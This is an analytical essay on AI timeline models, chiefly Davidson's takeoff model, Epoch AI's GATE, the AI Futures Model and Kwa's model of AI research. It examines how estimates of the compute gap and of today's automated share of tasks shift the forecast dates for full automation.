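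From the 20th to the 80th percentile, the date when AI reaches 20 percent automation varies by 29 years, and the interval from then to full automation varies by a little over six. Most of the uncertainty about when full automation arrives therefore comes from the 20 percent date. The gap also affects that date, since the 20 percent threshold is T minus the gap, but the spread in T affects it more. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* likewise ranks the gap second only to T among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

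The initial share influences these results indirectly, because Davidson capped it at 1 percent to rule out implausible values. The cap mostly removed combinations of a low T and a wide gap. According to Davidson's summary of the report, this lowered the median gap, which shortened the median interval from about five years to four. A higher cap would have kept more of the wide gaps and made the typical transition slower. The cap therefore shortened the interval by up to a year, which is more than most changes to GATE's initial share move the 20 percent date.

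In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, David Schneider-Joseph, the reviewer of Davidson's report, objects to changing one input at a time. This can mislead if the model is more sensitive to an input when the others are away from their defaults. He suggests averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, testing pairs of inputs together, and calculating how strongly each input correlates with the dates across the random runs.

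GATE's equations support his point. At the default T, doubling the gap fraction from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the 20 percent date by 3.6 years, but the effect ranges from 2.4 to five years across the range of T. The problem is worse in Davidson's model, because changing the gap while T stays at its default also changes the implied share of tasks that AI can do today. Correlations across the random runs would avoid this, but low values of T come with narrow gaps in those runs, so a correlation between narrow gaps and early dates could simply reflect the low T. Someone who saw only the correlation could conclude that narrowing the gap brings full automation forward, when with T fixed it delays it.

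Schneider-Joseph also found it so counterintuitive that a smaller gap goes with later full automation that he wanted a warning wherever this came up, including next to the online sensitivity analysis. Without one, readers may take a small gap for an "aggressive" assumption in every respect, when it actually implies a later arrival date along with a faster move from 20 to 100 percent automation.

### How good is the evidence for the gap?

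Schneider-Joseph called the compute gap "probably the most important input" to Davidson's model and rated his concerns about the evidence as severe. Davidson ranked T above the gap, and the random runs support that ranking for arrival dates. Schneider-Joseph's ranking is easier to defend for the length of the transition, or for a forecaster who infers T from today's share.

Davidson considered eight kinds of evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5:

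| Evidence | What it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| T | limits the gap from above, especially if T is low | 5 |
| AI abilities in 2022 | the 20% threshold is well above existing training runs | 3 |
| How long a task takes to show success or failure | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 OOMs, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
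| Brain size across animals | about 3 OOMs, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3 OOMs, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | a smaller gap | 4 |

The weighted average of the five rows with numbers is about 4.2 OOMs, close to his overall guess of 4.

According to the argument from task length, a system that has to work for a year before finding out whether it has done well needs about 30 million times as much computation per lesson (7.5 OOMs) as one that can tell within a second. Davidson expected the real difference between easy and hard tasks to be smaller, perhaps that between ten seconds and a month, which gives about 5 OOMs. He gave this argument little weight because he doubted that task length was a useful concept.

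One of his examples of how kinds of task differ compares two systems of similar size. GPT-1, an early language model with 117 million parameters, took about 1e19 FLOP to train. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had 139 million parameters and took about 2e23 FLOP, roughly 4 OOMs more. If part of the economy needs systems trained like AlphaStar while another part needs only language models, the gap could easily exceed 4 OOMs.

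The game of Go gives a much smaller figure. An intermediate amateur and the best player in the world are about 2,800 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points, so four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs, would cover that gap. Starting from the level at which people can earn money at Go roughly halves the number of OOMs.

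Comparisons between brains also tend to suggest a small compute gap. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. Davidson allowed a further factor of three for better "software" and concluded that 1 to 2 OOMs of training might be enough to get from chimpanzee to human ability. Among humans, a brain 10 percent larger is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. If AI followed the same pattern, 100 times as much training would allow a network ten times as large and add about 110 points, enough to move from an IQ of 45 to 155.

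Schneider-Joseph mainly objected that several of these comparisons don't measure the gap, which is the distance between the tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. How fast AI improves at Go, or even at language, is weak evidence of that distance, because AI had already crossed the entire human range in some fields when it had barely started in others. He accepted the brain comparisons, but only as loose lower bounds, because they treat intelligence as a single scale and ignore tasks to which machines are especially well or badly suited.

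This is why Schneider-Joseph objected to averaging the lower bounds. Someone who learns that a building is at least two storeys high, and then that it is at least five, shouldn't conclude that it has three and a half. He would take the largest credible bound, and thought some of the differences might add together. If language tasks span 4 OOMs of compute, and tasks that need training like AlphaStar's start 4 OOMs higher and span another 4, the easiest and hardest tasks could be more than 8 OOMs apart.

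Davidson anticipated part of this, noting in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the comparisons within a single field and between brains understate the gap. Among the numerical rows, he gave most weight to differences between kinds of task. He also used a gap smaller than the largest bound to represent the awkwardness of automating only part of a job. Schneider-Joseph doubted that this substitution works. A delay in putting AI to use and a smaller gap both shorten the measured interval, but they can affect growth quite differently, because a delay holds back the feedback from AI to research at every stage.

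The blog review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives a more informal argument for a wide gap, based on the 2 OOMs of compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The improvement between those models was perhaps smaller than the improvement from an AI that can do a fifth of jobs to one that can do all of them, which suggests a gap of more than 2 OOMs. The review describes Davidson's final distribution as running from 1 to 9 OOMs and densest around 4.

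Evidence from board games may support the same conclusion. The research group AI Impacts found that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson acknowledged that this was in tension with his forecast of a few years, and suggested that the compute gap might be at the high end of his estimates. Alternatively, progress in those games could have been slow because investment grew slowly and AI wasn't helping with the research, or the range of economic tasks could be narrower than the range of human skill at a game.

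If Schneider-Joseph is right and the gap is 6 OOMs instead of 4, the effect on the dates again depends on how the forecaster sets T. A forecaster who infers T from a share of 2.5 percent would raise it from 10^32.5 to about 10^35.3 and expect full automation two and a half years later at 12-fold growth. One who keeps T at 10^36 would expect it about two and a half years earlier in the simple two-speed model. Schneider-Joseph thought the transition could be slower than Davidson's model predicts, if a model of this kind applies at all. He also saw a good chance that a new technique, comparable to getting language models to reason step by step, would bring full automation much sooner than any version of the model allows.

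Davidson described his research on the gap as "fairly shallow" and named two kinds of evidence that deserved more work. One was how much more AI systems can do with 10 to 1,000 times as much training computation and the same algorithms. The other was what animals with brains 3 to 100 times smaller than a human's can do. If such animals couldn't do useful economic work even if evolution had optimised their brains for it, the gap is probably small. He also suggested estimating how much partial automation would speed up software research by asking AI researchers which tasks fill their working day and what percentage of those tasks AI could profitably perform. Their answers would also give an estimate of the initial share for AI research, and repeating the exercise for larger training runs would show roughly how quickly that share rises with each OOM.

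## What share of tasks is automated today, and what dates follow?

Published estimates of the automated share run from under 1 percent to 81 percent, mostly because they count different things. The highest estimates count everything machines have ever taken over, while others count only what AI could do for employers within a year, or only research at AI companies. For August 2026, defensible values run from about 1 to 26 percent. If effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, these values imply full automation between early 2030 and spring 2032. If it grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, the range is early 2034 to the end of 2038.

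### Where GATE's 10 percent comes from

In *GATE*, Epoch AI calls the initial share a "latent variable", meaning one that is not directly observed, and says it loosely corresponds to the fraction of tasks automated when the simulation starts. Epoch AI based its default of 10 percent on two kinds of evidence and set a range of 5 to 20 percent to allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction.

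Epoch AI estimated that 10 percent of tasks are already automated, based partly on computing's share of world output, which it says rose from nothing to 0.1 percent by the 2000s. In GATE's production function, that share grows as computers do more tasks, so Epoch AI could use it to infer the share of tasks automated.

That answer depends on the amount of hardware. With the hardware GATE assumes for 2025, computers doing 10 percent of tasks would earn $23 billion a year, or only 0.02 percent of output. Because tasks complement each other, less hardware on the same tasks would earn more in total. Roughly a tenth of that hardware would earn 0.1 percent of output. Epoch AI's figure may therefore fit the smaller hardware stock of the 2000s better than that of 2025.

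It also matters what counts as computing. Epoch AI mentions in a footnote that sales of all chips came to about 0.4 percent of world output in 2005. A much broader measure comes from the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, who put information technology's share of income in US private business at 3 percent. Solving GATE's equations for each of these figures, with the hardware of 2025, gives very different initial shares:

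| Computing's share of output | Initial share it implies |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 10% |
| 0.1% (Epoch AI's figure for the 2000s) | 17% |
| 0.4% (all chip sales in 2005) | about 25% |
| 3% (information technology in US business) | over a third |

The trend in that income share is another reason for caution. According to Jones and Tonetti, it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. Judged by this share alone, automation would appear to have reversed since 2000. Jones and Tonetti attribute the decline to complementarity, the same property that makes extra hardware earn so little in GATE.

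Epoch AI's other evidence is a 2019 study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who inferred automation from changes in labour's share of income, the productivity of different sectors and where people work. *GATE* reports that they found a net change of about 10 percent in the "task content of production" between 1987 and 2017.

This figure is the net change over thirty years, not the total share of tasks automated. It leaves out everything machines took over before 1987, and it can be smaller than the share they took over during the period. If machines took over 15 percent of tasks while new work for people made up for 5 percent, the net change would be 10 percent. The period also ends before the large language models that the forecasts are about, so most of the change must come from industrial robots, office software and other older technology.

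Both methods give 10 percent, but neither estimates what AI could do in 2025. This does little harm in GATE, because the initial share has no direct effect on the full-automation date. But a forecaster who used the 10 percent to infer T would be treating a rough measure of past computerisation as a measure of AI's abilities.

### Why past automation is a poor guide to AI's abilities

Jones and Tonetti estimate the total that the thirty-year change leaves out. In their model, a task counts as automated once firms produce it with capital instead of labour, whatever the machine. A combine harvester counts as much as a language model does. The January 2026 version of the paper by Jones and Tonetti gives these shares for US private business:

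| Year | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

Jones and Tonetti got these figures from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report. The tool listed essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, then classified each task by whether machines were doing it in each decade. It split partly automated tasks into subtasks. Jones and Tonetti average the results with equal weights, whereas Davidson weights tasks by pay.

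In the March 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. The sector estimates are at least plausible, with about half of tasks automated in retail and more than 85 percent in computers and electronics. But the results depend heavily on these estimates. At the measured pace of automation, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation was actually half as fast, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

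The choice of tasks matters too. For the car industry, the prompt asked for tasks that people or machines performed both in 1950 and today, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens. A list like this leaves out work that has appeared since 1950, so people may still have plenty to do even if machines have taken over most of the tasks on it.

Inferring T from the 81 percent figure gives an absurd result. On the curve in Davidson's program, a system that can do 81 percent of tasks is only about 0.9 OOMs below full automation. If the AI systems of late 2024, at 1e27 effective FLOP, had been at that point, 12-fold growth would have brought full automation in autumn 2025.

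The calculation fails because training larger AI models had almost nothing to do with the 81 percent. Engineers built a different machine for each job, and improving a combine harvester doesn't help automate legal work. Davidson makes the same point with a longer stretch of history in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. People may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that were far from able to automate the rest. He thinks AI could likewise automate 20 percent of today's tasks with methods that don't lead to 100 percent.

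Jones and Tonetti found that since 1950, machines have taken over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, machines would take over 20 percent of the tasks people were doing in 2020 by about 2033, even without more capable AI. After a century, people would still be doing 18 percent of them. A forecaster who counts every kind of automation towards the 20 percent could therefore see that share reached on the predicted date and learn nothing about T.

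Davidson's definition avoids most of this problem because it weights tasks by earnings in 2020, so a task that machines had fully taken over by then has zero weight. His estimate of under 1 percent and the 81 percent can both be right, since his estimate covers only work that people were still paid to do, while the 81 percent includes work that machines had already taken over. If AI could do 2.5 percent of the remaining 19 percent, the total would rise by less than half a percentage point.

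GATE mixes the two by counting past automation in the initial share and then holding that share constant until training runs are large enough for AI to automate more tasks. But past automation did not depend on reaching such a threshold, and by Jones and Tonetti's figures it raised the automated share by 9 percentage points between 2000 and 2023.

### Reading the share off AI's revenue

Davidson based his 2023 estimate of under 1 percent on AI's economic value. Extending his method roughly, from $100 billion at the start of 2023 with his doubling time of two years, gives about $350 billion by August 2026, which corresponds to 0.7 percent of cognitive tasks. By his method, 1 percent is therefore a generous economy-wide figure for 2026.

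But revenue measures what customers have bought, while Davidson's test is about the automation they could profitably arrange within a year. His forecasts show that the two could differ widely. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave a 15 percent chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year, which the revenue method would count as about 6 percent of tasks, when it became able to disempower humanity. He expected such AI to be able to do more than 60 percent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 percent. In that case, the revenue method would miss at least nine tenths of what AI could do.

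Revenue could understate the ability of AI systems if companies use their best systems to build better ones instead of selling them, or if regulation and slow-moving customers hold back sales. Revenue can also overstate ability if customers pay for trials that they later abandon.

### Measures from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. By this index, its AI model Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Like the 2.5 percent in the 2025 recalibration of Davidson's model, these figures cover AI research alone.

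The 26 percent counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. A company that still needs the supervisor hasn't replaced everyone who used to do the work, so in that respect the index overstates the automated share in Davidson's sense. It can also understate that share, since Claude may do most of the labour on a project that a person leads.

A measure with a cut-off like this can jump when ability changes only moderately. Suppose that on a quarter of projects, Claude did 70 percent of the work in February, with a researcher in charge, and 85 percent in August, with the researcher only checking. The share of projects that Claude leads would rise from zero to 25 percent, although its share of the work on those projects rose by only 15 percentage points.

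Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the models consistently overstate Claude's role, both figures are too high. That bias alone would not explain the rise, because it would have inflated the February figure too. Outside raters could check for it by applying the same definitions to the same projects.

Measuring automation as a share of current work has a further problem, which the 2025 recalibration mentions in connection with Davidson's weights: when AI makes a task cheap, people order more of it. For example, a team might spend 5 of every 100 hours testing code. If AI takes over the testing and the team then runs ten times as many tests, AI does the equivalent of 50 hours of work while people do 95, so AI does about a third of the total. The automated share of the original mix of tasks is still only 5 percent.

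Outside AI research, the available measures are narrower. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, measures capability by giving AI agents whole freelance projects and having people judge whether a client would accept the results. This is fairly close to Davidson's idea of replacing the worker. However, an agent that did four fifths of every project but finished none would score zero, even though it might save its users a lot of time.

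The Anthropic Economic Index sorts people's conversations with Claude by work task, so its percentages are shares of Claude use. Programming can make up a large share of those conversations even if it is a small share of the world's paid work.

The US Census Bureau measures AI use even more coarsely, by asking firms whether they use it at all. The share answering yes to that question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A firm where AI drafts one newsletter counts the same as one where it handles every insurance claim, so the 22 percent can't stand in for a share of tasks, even though it is close to Anthropic's 26 percent.

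### Dates from the shares of August 2026

Inferring T from these shares also requires a current estimate of effective compute. The recalibration's figure for late 2024 is 10^27. Extrapolating from it at 12-fold annual growth adds 1.8 OOMs over twenty months, which gives about 10^28.8 for August 2026. At the 2.5-fold growth of Davidson's original online model, the figure would be only about 10^27.7.

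Three values for the share seem defensible:

- **1 percent of all cognitive tasks**, from Davidson's revenue method, rounded up.
- **8 percent of all cognitive tasks**, from converting Anthropic's 26 percent of AI research with the ratio in Davidson's model (6 percent of all tasks to about 20 percent of research).
- **26 percent**, from taking Anthropic's figure at face value and assuming that other work is just as easy to automate.

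The table uses the recalibration's rule of half an order of magnitude per doubling for shares up to 20 percent, extending it slightly below its starting point of 1.25 percent. For higher shares, it uses the curve in Davidson's program. The table includes only direct effects.

| Share in August 2026 | Distance to T | T | Full automation at 12-fold growth a year | At half an OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
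| 1% | 6.2 OOMs | 10^35.0 | spring 2032 | end of 2038 |
| 8% | 4.7 OOMs | 10^33.5 | end of 2030 | end of 2035 |
| 26% | 3.7 OOMs | 10^32.5 | early 2030 | early 2034 |

The estimates of the share differ by a factor of 26, which shifts the projected date by a little over two years at the faster growth rate and by five years at the slower one. The middle row deserves the most weight because it uses the newest evidence and allows for AI research being easier to automate than most work. Its weak points are that the conversion comes from a model rather than data and that supervised work counts as automated. If only half of the work Claude leads would pass Davidson's test, the share drops to 4 percent and the date is less than six months later at 12-fold growth.

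The date in the last row, for a share of 26 percent, doesn't depend on the part of the curve below 20 percent, where the evidence is thinnest. If that part instead follows Davidson's best guess of a full OOM per doubling, the date for a share of 1 percent moves from spring 2032 to spring 2034, and the date for 8 percent moves from the end of 2030 to the summer of 2031. The date for 26 percent stays in early 2030, though it still depends on the gap between 20 and 100 percent, which the table holds at 4 OOMs.

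If the curve describes AI research rather than the whole economy, AI would be able to do all AI research by early 2030, and full automation of other work would come later.

### Matching the share to the right systems

If the estimate of 10^28.8 is wrong, T changes but the dates don't, as long as the automated share and the compute figure describe the same systems. The same is true of the 1e27 in the recalibration.

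If a forecaster combines the 26 percent automated share from August 2026 with the 1e27 compute figure from late 2024, T comes out at 10^30.7 instead of 10^32.5, and full automation moves from early 2030 to mid-2028 at 12-fold annual growth. Combining the 2.5 percent share from late 2024 with the compute figure from August 2026 raises T to 10^34.3 and moves the date to autumn 2031. Either mismatch shifts the date by twenty months, the time between the two sets of systems. If compute grows by only half an OOM a year, the same error in T shifts the date by about three and a half years.

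Research agents that work on a problem for hours use far more computation per task than a chatbot giving a quick answer. If the systems behind the 26 percent had that advantage over those of late 2024, some of the rise in the automated share came from longer thinking and not from larger training runs or better algorithms. A forecaster who ignored this would attribute too much of the rise to training and overestimate how much further growth in training would add.

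Anthropic's two readings test the method, because T should not change in six months. The same extrapolation puts frontier systems at about 10^28.25 in February 2026. The February reading, a share of under 1 percent, places them at least 6.2 OOMs below T, so T is at least 10^34.4 and full automation comes in late 2031 or later. The August reading gives a T of 10^32.5 and full automation in early 2030, so the inferred T fell by about 2 OOMs in six months.

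Both readings fit the same curve and the same T only if effective compute grew about 300-fold between February and August. At 12-fold annual growth, it would have grown about 3.5-fold. Either the curve for AI research is much steeper than Davidson's at this level, or the share that Claude leads differs from the share that AI can automate. The cut-off effect makes the second explanation more likely. In that case, the February reading was probably too low as a measure of ability, and the rise since then overstates how fast ability grew.

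### The 2025 forecasts of research automation

In the recalibration's central scenario, AI would be able to automate at least 10 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20 percent by the end of 2026, 50 percent by the end of 2027 and 100 percent in 2028.

Compared directly with Anthropic's index, the forecast for 2025 was much too high, and the forecast for 2026 came true at least four months early. Two months after the 2025 deadline, Claude led less than 1 percent of research at Anthropic. By August 2026, it led 26 percent.

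But the forecasts concern what AI *could* automate with suitable tools, while the index records how much work one company had AI lead. AI can normally do a task before people use it for that task, so the February reading doesn't show that AI was unable to automate 10 percent of research at the end of 2025. Researchers may have needed a few months to change how they worked. The August reading is better evidence for the second forecast, because Claude could not have led a quarter of the work without being able to do much of it. It is unclear how much of the work still depends on the supervisors.

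The other two scenarios look less plausible. In the aggressive one, 2025-level AI systems could already automate more than a third of AI research, and AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026. That date is no longer credible, because in August Claude led only about a quarter of research at its own developer, and did so under supervision. The conservative scenario started from 1 percent in late 2024 and had a longer curve and slower growth, so the share would have reached only about 2 to 4 percent by August 2026. That range fits the February reading better than the August reading of 26 percent, which would need a heavy discount for supervision to fall that far.

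Starting from 2.5 percent in late 2024 and assuming 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, the central curve predicts almost exactly the 26 percent figure for August 2026. This match is only weak evidence for the curve, since the same calculation gives 14 percent for February. The forecast for the end of 2027 will be a better test. At 12-fold growth, the curve takes until December 2027 to cover the 1.4 OOMs between 26 and 50 percent. If Claude's share passes 50 percent well before then while effective compute grows no faster than expected, either the curve is too flat for AI research or the index is still measuring how readily researchers let Claude take the lead.

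## Do other timeline models depend on the initial share in the same way?

In other models too, the initial share has a large effect on the final date only if the modeller uses it to calculate how much computation the final milestone requires. The AI Futures Project set the two separately in the model it released in December 2025, but since August 2026 it has also offered a version that calculates the requirement from how much AI helps today. Thomas Kwa's short model of AI research always calculates the requirement this way. An economic model by Korinek and Suh needs no separate starting share, because its distribution of tasks already implies one.

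### The AI Futures Model

The main milestone in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Using 5 percent of the company's computing power, it would do as much coding on its own as today's staff would without AI. This is much narrower than full automation in Davidson's model or GATE.

The December version bases the compute requirement on METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. The modeller guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extrapolates the trend until it reaches that level. One developer's median guess was 125 years of human work, which Kwa thought was far more than necessary.

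A separate input, "coding uplift", represents the amount of coding that AI already does. It is the factor by which AI multiplies the work of a company's programmers. A developer explains in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that today's uplift sets the lower end of the coding automation curve, and the requirement taken from time horizons sets the point where the curve reaches 100 percent. A higher estimate of today's uplift therefore flattens the curve without moving its endpoint, as a higher initial share does in GATE.

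That leaves only the feedback effect, which is small at the start. At one developer's median settings, AI was making software research overall 1.1 times as fast, so research without AI's help would have been about 9 percent slower. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a new estimate of coding uplift among its minor changes.

According to Kwa's notes on the model's sensitivity analysis, the Automated Coder's date depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, how long a doubling takes now, and the time horizon required. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, reported that an exponential trend gave 2034 with his other settings, five years later than the accelerating trend he preferred. With the faster doubling time of recent systems, about four months, even the exponential trend gave 2030. A steeper trend brings the milestone closer because the developers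 extrapolate that trend to get the requirement.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which the developers prefer, extrapolates coding uplift. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, so

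months to Automated Coder = 5 × log₂(19 / (uplift today − 1))

The table applies this to other values of today's uplift. To allow comparison with the other models, it also converts uplift into a share of coding tasks. The conversion assumes that AI does its share instantly and programmers move to the remaining tasks, so uplift equals 1 / (1 − share).

| Coding uplift, August 2026 | Equivalent share | Months left | Automated Coder |
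|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 4% | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 33 | spring 2029 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 24 | summer 2028 |
| 2 | 50% | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | 75% | 13 | autumn 2027 |

The first two values are the ends of the range METR found in a study of programmers. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The value of 1.7 is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour, and 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The date moves by about two and a half years across the whole table, but by less than a year between 1.7 and 4.

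If today's value of uplift minus 1 were twice as large, the wait would be exactly one doubling time shorter. If the doubling time were 10 months instead of 5, every wait in the table would be twice as long, and so would the difference between any two rows. The estimate of today's uplift therefore matters more to someone who expects slow progress, as the initial share does in the 2025 recalibration of Davidson's model. With a 5-month doubling time, raising the uplift required for an Automated Coder from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

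The full model applies the same idea to effective compute instead of calendar time. The three unknowns in its coding automation curve are the level today, the shape, and the point where AI can do all coding tasks. Previously, the modeller set the third using a guess about time horizons. In the uplift version, the modeller enters today's uplift and its doubling time, and the program uses them to calculate the compute needed to reach that point. A higher uplift or a shorter doubling time therefore makes the Automated Coder arrive sooner.

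Time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which surprised the developers and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and one of them had seen results from the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift settings.

They also corrected the kind of error that comes from counting AI's current help to researchers twice. The earlier program set today's rate of progress equal to what it would have been without AI. As AI's help grew, the program therefore underestimated the effective compute behind the observed gains in time horizon, and it would have predicted an Automated Coder too early.

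### Kwa's model of AI research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and calls the inputs educated guesses. It covers AI research only, and its automation curve is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of effective compute:

share = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

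Here E is the effective compute of the best AI, E_half is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of all AI research tasks, and v is the steepness of the curve. Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

For January 2026, he assumes that AI could automate between 25 and 50 percent of AI research. This share and the steepness together determine E_half. If the share was 50 percent, the best systems were already at E_half. If it was 25 percent and 1/v is 2.85, the middle of the range, they needed 23 times as much effective compute to reach it.

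In the random runs, the median date for 99 percent automation is mid-2032 or the end of 2032 (Kwa gives both), and most runs reach it in the early to mid-2030s. The date depends most on how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and on 1/v. The other inputs, including today's share, have modest effects.

A calculation with constant growth shows why the share ranks so low. Kwa has software efficiency growing fivefold a year at the start and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. If that continued, the years from January 2026 to 99 percent automation would be:

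| Share in January 2026 | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 37.5% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

In Kwa's model, doubling the initial share brings 99 percent automation forward by between eight months and 1.8 years, while going from the flattest curve to the steepest brings it forward by five or six years. A steeper curve always makes 99 percent automation arrive sooner in this model, but it delays full automation in Davidson's model when T is fixed. Kwa fixes the curve at today's share and lets its upper end move.

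Kwa's curve is closely related to the simplified uplift forecast. If uplift is 1 / (1 − share), then uplift minus 1 equals share / (1 − share), which on Kwa's curve is (E / E_half)^v. This ratio grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. With 13-fold growth in effective compute, Kwa's range for the steepness v gives doubling times of about 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end. The comparison is loose because one forecast covers coding and the other covers all AI research.

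The models differ most near full automation. Kwa's share never reaches 100 percent, a deliberately conservative assumption, so his model has no full-automation date. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes another 1/v OOMs of effective compute, which is about two and a half years at the middle setting and 13-fold growth. The AI Futures Model instead uses a logistic curve that levels off at 105 percent by default, so it crosses 100 percent at a finite amount of compute. Its developers think it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. Kwa finds the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary.

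Readers questioned the automation curve in the comments on *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. One added bottlenecks between tasks to the model, which delayed the projected date by perhaps two years. The same reader found that the date depended heavily on the shape of the curve and the growth of computing power. A developer of the AI Futures Model thought Kwa's results gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040. Kwa replied that he was less certain overall than the model's output implied, and that nobody yet had hard data on uplift.

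### A distribution of tasks instead of a line

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how automation would affect wages and output. It orders tasks by computational complexity, interpreted as the compute needed to perform each one. As technology advances, machines can do every task up to a rising level of complexity, and the automated share is the fraction of tasks below that level. Physical tasks fit the same scheme because many movements that people find easy take a lot of computation.

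GATE's straight line is a special case in which the tasks beyond the initial share are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute. If those tasks cluster in the middle of that range instead, the automated share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The modeller's choice of distribution and starting level of technology determines the initial share, so adding a different starting share would contradict the distribution. A modeller could still use an estimate of today's share to choose between distributions, but the answer would depend on the shape of those distributions.

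For example, suppose today's systems are 3 OOMs of compute above the easiest task and can do 12.5 percent of all tasks. If tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute, 3 OOMs is an eighth of the whole range, and the hardest task is another 21 OOMs away. If the distribution is a triangle with its peak in the middle, 3 OOMs is a quarter of the range, and the hardest task is only 9 OOMs away.

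Korinek and Suh consider bounded distributions of task difficulty, in which some task is the hardest that people do, and unbounded ones, in which there is always a harder task. Full automation is possible only in the bounded case. The upper bound plays the same role as T, and they assume it rather than infer it from today's performance. Kwa's logistic curve corresponds to an unbounded distribution, and the AI Futures Model's curve corresponds to a bounded one.

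A steeper curve brings full automation closer here only if the upper tail gets shorter. If the hardest task stays the same, packing the other tasks closer together doesn't directly change the date. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarizes a baseline scenario with a bounded distribution and full automation within 20 years, and an aggressive one with a shorter tail and full automation within 5. The 5 and 20 years match the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for human-level AI, so the scenarios are better read as assumptions about the tail than as independent forecasts.

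### Estimating the slope from two observations

One measurement of the automated share gives a position on the curve, and the forecaster still has to assume how steep the curve is. A second measurement at another date gives an estimate of the slope. For a logistic curve, the calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of share / (1 − share), which rise in a straight line as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate:

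years left = years between observations × (log-odds of target − log-odds now) / (rise in log-odds)

Kwa calculated such a slope in the discussion of his model. He supposed that AI could automate at most 20 percent of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.6, at the start of 2026. The log-odds rose by 0.88 in that year, from −1.39 to −0.51. A share of 99 percent has log-odds of 4.60, which is 5.11 higher, so reaching it at the same rate would take another 5.8 years, until late 2031. Since 20 percent was a maximum, the true slope could be steeper and the date earlier.

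Kwa took the uplift of 1.6 from the AI Futures Model's website. A developer replied that the figure was out of date and should be 1.8, which corresponds to a share of 44 percent. With that correction, the same calculation gives early 2030 instead of late 2031. The date moves by 1.7 years because the higher second observation puts AI further along the curve and also makes the curve steeper. If the slope had come from another source, the correction would have moved the date by only four months.

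An error in the first observation can change the projected date even more. If the share was really 30 percent at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, the log-odds rose by only 0.34, and at that rate the share would take another 15 years to reach 99 percent. If it started at 10 percent, it would take another three years. Two observations a year apart are useful only if both are fairly accurate or the share changed a lot between them.

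The slope per year must also be converted into a slope per order of magnitude of effective compute if growth in effective compute might change. Kwa equated the rise of 0.88 with a 45-fold increase in effective compute, which implies a 1/v of about 4.3, just above his own range. At his model's initial growth of 13-fold a year, the same rise implies about 2.9, near the middle of that range. The two values give the same date if growth stays constant, but different dates if spending on computing slows.

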